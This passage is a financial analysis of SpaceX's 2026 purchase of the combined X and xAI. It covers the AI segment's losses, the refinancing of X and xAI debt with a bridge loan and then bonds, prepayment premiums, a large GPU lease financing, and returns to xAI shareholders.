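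The segment's operating loss of $6.4 billion was four times the loss in 2024. Revenue grew by $581 million to $3.2 billion, with $365 million of the growth from X and Grok subscriptions, but costs grew by $5.4 billion. Research and development accounted for $3.9 billion of the cost increase: $1.7 billion for chip depreciation, $1.4 billion for computing infrastructure and cloud services, and $0.8 billion mainly for staff. The segment also recorded $487 million of restructuring costs, mostly for settlements with employees Musk had dismissed from Twitter in 2022.

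About $4.6 billion of the segment's costs were depreciation, amortization and stock-based pay, which used no cash that year. Excluding those and the restructuring costs, the segment lost $1.2 billion. Building data centers therefore took about ten times as much money as running the two businesses, before interest.

Series D, the 2025 part of Series E, the June debt and the November lease brought in about $30 billion. Capital spending, the $1.2 billion loss and interest used roughly $16 billion, which left much of the Series E money for 2026. The segment needed that money because it made an operating loss of $2.5 billion on revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026.

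SpaceX has since found other customers for the Memphis data centers. Fortune (2026) argues that its agreements with Anthropic and Google show that it can earn billions of dollars from equipment it already has. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay a monthly fee until May 2029, but either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice. SpaceX, however, has guaranteed years of rent to Valor.

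## How SpaceX repaid the debt in 2026

At the end of 2025, X and xAI owed $17,460 million on five debts. X owed $6,504 million on the floating-rate loan from the Twitter purchase and $5,966 million on its 9.5% loan. xAI owed $995 million on each of its two term loans and $3,000 million on its notes. Almost none of this was due before 2029. SpaceX bought the combined company on February 2, 2026. By March 5, it had repaid all five debts with bank loans at less than half the average interest rate on those debts.

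### A default on an unused credit line

The purchase put SpaceX in default on a $1.5 billion credit line it had arranged a year earlier and never used. SpaceX attributes the default to the amount of debt its new subsidiaries already had.

The credit line had no collateral, so the banks had a claim only on SpaceX itself. If X or xAI failed, that company's own lenders would collect from its assets first, and SpaceX, as the owner, would get what was left. Loan contracts with parent companies therefore often limit how much subsidiaries may owe. X and xAI together owed more than $17 billion.

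SpaceX had missed no payment, and the group's total debt was probably within the credit line's other limit of 3.75 times EBITDA, since the group owed $22.0 billion at the end of 2025, about 3.3 times its adjusted EBITDA for the year. On March 2 the banks waived the default and amended the contract. The same day, SpaceX began repaying the subsidiaries' debts, which had caused the default.

### The bridge loan

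SpaceX raised the money with a $20 billion bridge loan from Goldman Sachs, Bank of America, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk’s debt costs*. The loan was due in September 2027, and SpaceX could extend it by up to six months for a fee. The margin over SOFR was between 0.75 and 1.75 percentage points, depending on SpaceX's credit rating. X had been paying a margin of 6.50 points and xAI 7.25.

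The banks asked for no collateral, but three subsidiaries guaranteed the loan: X Corp., X.AI LLC and CTC Property, which rents xAI's chips from Valor. X and xAI had not previously been responsible for each other's debts, but the guarantees made each liable for the full $20 billion, alongside SpaceX.

SpaceX got the low rate because of its own earnings. Its Connectivity segment, which runs the Starlink satellite internet service, made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025. The loan contract barred SpaceX from selling Starlink. It also required SpaceX to use the net proceeds of a public share sale to pay down the loan within six months of receiving them, along with the proceeds of certain new borrowing.

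Morgan Stanley did not tell the old lenders where their repayment was coming from. Bloomberg Law pointed to the $20 billion that xAI had raised in January, but the bridge loan covered the whole repayment. Reuters revealed the loan in April in *SpaceX refinanced debt with stopgap $20 billion loan before IPO filing* (Wang and French, 2026), which reported that the loan had helped cut SpaceX's total debt from $22.05 billion to $20.07 billion. The higher figure includes the first Valor lease, but the lower one appears to exclude all the Valor leases. With them, SpaceX owed $29.1 billion at the end of March.

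### What early repayment cost

The terms in SpaceX's prospectus imply prepayment premiums of about $673 million. SpaceX actually paid $1,163 million.

| Debt | Principal at end of 2025 | Premium in the stated terms | Premium paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| X floating-rate loan | $6,504 million | None | None |
| X 9.5% loan | $5,966 million | 7.13% | $425 million (7.1%) |
| xAI's two term loans | $1,990 million | 3% | $221 million (11.1%) |
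| xAI notes | $3,000 million | 6.25% | $518 million (17.3%) |

The whole difference came from xAI's debt. The Standard, citing Bloomberg, reported that xAI would redeem the notes at about $1.17 on the dollar because investors had expected them to stay outstanding for at least two years. This suggests that the notes had a "make-whole" clause, which is common in high-interest bonds. Under such a clause, a borrower that repays before a certain date must compensate lenders for the interest they would have earned up to that date and for the premium due then.

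On xAI's notes, the date was probably July 15, 2027. Interest from March 2026 until then would have been about 17% of face value, and the premium would have added 6.25%. Noteholders were getting this money early, so it has to be discounted. At 4% a year, the remaining payments were worth about $1.17 for each dollar of face value, which matches the reported price. The prospectus gives 6.25% as the premium before July 2027, but it was more likely the premium for the following year.

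SpaceX recorded a loss of $1,526 million on the repayment in its first-quarter accounts. Besides the premiums, the loss included a non-cash write-off of about $363 million in fees and discounts from when X and xAI borrowed the money. The companies had been spreading these costs over the life of the debts and still had $390 million left to expense at the end of 2025.

SpaceX paid $18.905 billion in cash, including roughly $280 million of accrued interest. That left about $1.1 billion of the bridge loan for other purposes.

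Repaying X's floating-rate loan was an easy decision because the loan had no early-repayment premium and its interest rate was more than twice the bridge loan's. X's 9.5% loan did have a premium, but its rate was 4.9 percentage points higher than the bridge loan's, so the interest saved would cover the premium in about 17 months. Waiting until late October 2026, when that premium fell to 4.75%, would have cost SpaceX more in extra interest than it saved on the premium.

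The financial case for repaying xAI's notes was weaker. At the bridge loan's rate, SpaceX would need more than two years of interest savings to recover the premium, because it had in effect paid most of the notes' interest up to July 2027 in advance. It probably had other reasons to repay them. The notes gave their holders first claim on xAI's assets and restricted what xAI could do with those assets, and SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public.

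### How the lenders came out

The noteholders did best. A fund that bought at full price in June 2025 earned about 8.5% in interest and 17.3% from the premium, or roughly 26% in just over eight months. Investors who had turned down the debt were right to worry about xAI's finances, but SpaceX repaid the noteholders.

Funds that bought X's 9.5% loan at full price in February 2025 earned about 17% in just over a year. The banks sold the last part of that loan in April 2025 at 98 cents on the dollar, and SpaceX repaid it ten months later at 107 cents. Holders of X's floating-rate loan received no premium, but most had paid 97 cents on the dollar or less and collected more than 10% a year in interest.

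### Interest before and after

Assuming a SOFR of 3.7%, roughly its level in early 2026, the five old debts cost about $1.84 billion a year in interest. The bridge loan's effective rate was 4.58% at the end of March, or $916 million a year. The Next Web reported this drop as a halving, which understates the improvement because SpaceX was borrowing $2.5 billion more than X and xAI had owed.

| Borrowing | Amount | Interest per year | Interest per $100 borrowed |
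|---|---|---|---|
| Five old debts | $17.5 billion | $1.84 billion | $10.53 |
| Bridge loan, March 2026 | $20.0 billion | $0.92 billion | $4.58 |
| Bonds, June 2026 | $25.0 billion | $1.46 billion | $5.86 |

SpaceX replaced the bridge loan with bonds, which it sold on June 23, less than two weeks after its public share sale. The bonds run for five to 30 years and pay 5.35% to 6.65% interest. SpaceX (2026) announced that it would use the proceeds to repay the loan in full, which left the money from the share sale free for other spending.

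Replacing the bridge loan with the bonds raised SpaceX's annual borrowing cost by $1.28 per $100. In return, SpaceX fixed its interest rate and no longer had $20 billion due by 2028. The bonds still cost $4.67 less per $100 each year than X and xAI's old debts, which saves about $815 million a year on the $17.5 billion the two companies had owed.

Investors placed $89 billion of orders for SpaceX's first bonds (Stanciuc, 2026, *SpaceX draws $89 billion in demand for its debut bond sale*), more than 3.5 times the amount sold. A year earlier, orders for xAI's debt were 1.5 times the amount sold. SpaceX had an investment-grade credit rating, so it could sell to insurers and other cautious investors that buy little or no junk-rated debt.

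These investors still wanted extra interest. According to Quartz (2026), the ten-year bonds paid 1.4 percentage points more than US Treasury bonds; the premium on bonds from Intel, which has a similar rating, was about half a point smaller. Even so, by the end of June 25, the bonds had lost about $305 million, or 1.2% of their face value, relative to Treasuries, according to Alliance News' *SpaceX bond sale weakens as traders 'scratching heads' over valuation* (2026). The buyers bore this loss, and SpaceX's interest payments stayed the same.

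Analysts expected SpaceX to borrow again. Ross Pamphilon of Impax Asset Management thought the company's credit depended largely on Starlink's growth and on whether the AI business could support itself before the equity ran out, according to Outlook Business' *SpaceX Sells $25 Bn Bonds to Refinance Elon Musk's X, xAI Debt*.

### The $40 billion financing of October 2026

SpaceX's next large borrowing was more expensive. In October 2026 it arranged $40 billion in financing for Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Musk called the deal debt, but *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Leasing Deal with Private Credit Players* (Miller, 2026) describes it as a finance lease, a long rental that works much like a loan. Apollo buys the chips and rents them to SpaceX for about five years. BlackRock, KKR and Goldman Sachs's asset management business are among the investors that promised money.

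The amount had grown to $44 billion by late November (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX turns to Apollo and Goldman Sachs for record Nvidia GPU financing*). On December 1 SpaceX signed a lease for up to $51.3 billion of equipment. The borrowing is about the same size as the $44 billion financing, although EconoTimes' *SpaceX Secures Up to $51.3 Billion GPU Financing Deal* (2026) presents the deal as larger. SpaceX must pay 15% of the price itself, up to $7.7 billion, before each batch is bought. The rest, about $43.6 billion, is financed at an average of 8.28% (Second Order by TKN, 2026, *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs*).

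Lenders' fears about AI had raised the interest rates on SpaceX's debt. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *SpaceX $40 billion debt deal gets pricey as AI fears spread*, had reported expected rates of 7.75% on a safer part of the deal secured by chips and 8.3% on the lowest-rated part. Four days later, Hoffman (2026), in *AI fears add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX’s debt*, reported a rate of up to 8.75% on the most expensive part, compared with 6.65% on the most expensive of the June bonds.

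That comparison understates the increase, because the 6.65% was for 30-year bonds. SpaceX's five-year bonds, which are closer in length to the lease, pay 5.35%, almost three points less than the lease's average. Fear of an AI downturn may not explain the whole gap, because Treasury yields may have moved since June and the lenders were also promising money months in advance for chips due in 2027.

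Musk argued that the deal showed SpaceX's strength. He credited its investment-grade rating and its revenue from rockets and Starlink, and wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies dependent on AI data centers, according to MarketWatch's *Musk says SpaceX landed a $40 billion debt deal* (2026). The interest rates partly support his argument. SpaceX's rate is about four percentage points lower than the rate xAI paid on its notes in 2025, although SpaceX is borrowing more than eight times as much as xAI did in June of that year.

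The lease also requires SpaceX to repay the money quickly. Each quarter's rent is one-nineteenth of the amount financed, plus interest. If all the equipment were in place at once, the first quarterly payment would be about $3.2 billion. For comparison, third-quarter 2026 revenue was $7.56 billion in the SpaceX segment that sells computing power, Grok and the coding tool Cursor.

### What shareholders received

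SpaceX paid for the combined company mostly with its own shares. It valued each of the combined company's shares at $75.46, the price that Series E buyers had paid, and exchanged it for 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. This exchange rate valued a SpaceX share at about $527. SpaceX issued 443.4 million shares and paid $2.9 billion in cash, for a total price of about $236 billion. Among preferred shareholders, only eligible people working for the company who held Series A shares could choose cash.

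In May 2026 SpaceX split each of its shares into five, so one old xAI share became about 0.72 of a new SpaceX share. The prospectus for SpaceX's public share sale gave an expected price of $135 per share.

| | Series D | Series E |
|---|---|---|
| Price paid per xAI share | $36.56 | $75.46 |
| Gain when SpaceX bought xAI | 106% | 0% |
| Gain at $135 per SpaceX share | 165% | 28% |
| Gain at $116 per SpaceX share (August 2026) | 127% | 10% |

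Series D buyers had more than doubled their money in about seven months. People who had owned X before it merged with xAI did about as well, because the parent's shares had a similar value at the time of the merger.

Series E buyers depended on SpaceX's share price rising after the purchase, and they had given up the protections of preferred stock in the exchange. They broke even at a share price of about $105. The broker XTB (2026) put the shares near $116 in early August, about 10% above their late-July low, so Series E buyers had made almost nothing at that low.

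The gains at $135 existed only on paper. Fortune (2026) reported that shareholders from before the public sale could not sell until SpaceX published its second-quarter results in August, and could then sell only part of their holdings. By then the price had fallen by more than half from its peak.

The exchange ratio determined how much of the company SpaceX's existing shareholders gave up. The Next Web valued SpaceX and xAI together at $1.25 trillion, which means xAI's shareholders received nearly a fifth of the combined company. Musk controlled both companies, as he had when xAI bought X. Series E provides some outside evidence for xAI's price, because professional investors had just paid it. However, they had bought preferred stock, which had better protection than SpaceX's common shares.

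### Did xAI need rescuing?

Bloomberg Law's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) presents the purchase as a rescue of a company with billions of dollars of debt, well-funded rivals and little revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses. That description of its revenue is doubtful for the combined company, whose $3.2 billion of revenue in 2025 excludes any payments from SpaceX.

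The combined company was not close to default. It had raised $19.4 billion from Series E and was meeting the terms of its loans, and most of its debt was not due for at least three years. At the end of 2025, SpaceX estimated that xAI's notes were worth about 106 cents on the dollar, more than they would have been worth if lenders had expected the company to fail.

The view that SpaceX rescued xAI is stronger when applied to xAI's plans. The AI segment was losing money before it paid any interest, and its spending on data centers was rising. SpaceX's capital spending across all its businesses reached $18.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to XTB, nearly as much as xAI raised in its Series E. On its own, xAI would have needed to raise money again soon or build more slowly, and it would have kept paying more than 10% interest on its debt.

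SpaceX's *S-1* (2026) gives a different reason for the purchase, which is that the company wants to put AI data centers in orbit. It would use its rockets and satellite factories to deploy them and xAI to develop the models. The board tied part of Musk's pay to this plan in March 2026, when it replaced his xAI stock award with 302.1 million SpaceX shares. He receives the shares only if SpaceX's market value reaches certain levels and the company completes data centers beyond Earth with an enormous amount of computing power.

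SpaceX could have supplied launches to xAI under a contract, without buying it or taking on its debt. Owning xAI lets SpaceX use its own credit to pay for the whole project, but so far the borrowing has gone mainly to computing on the ground. Miller reports that the chips in the October deal are also for ground-based data centers.
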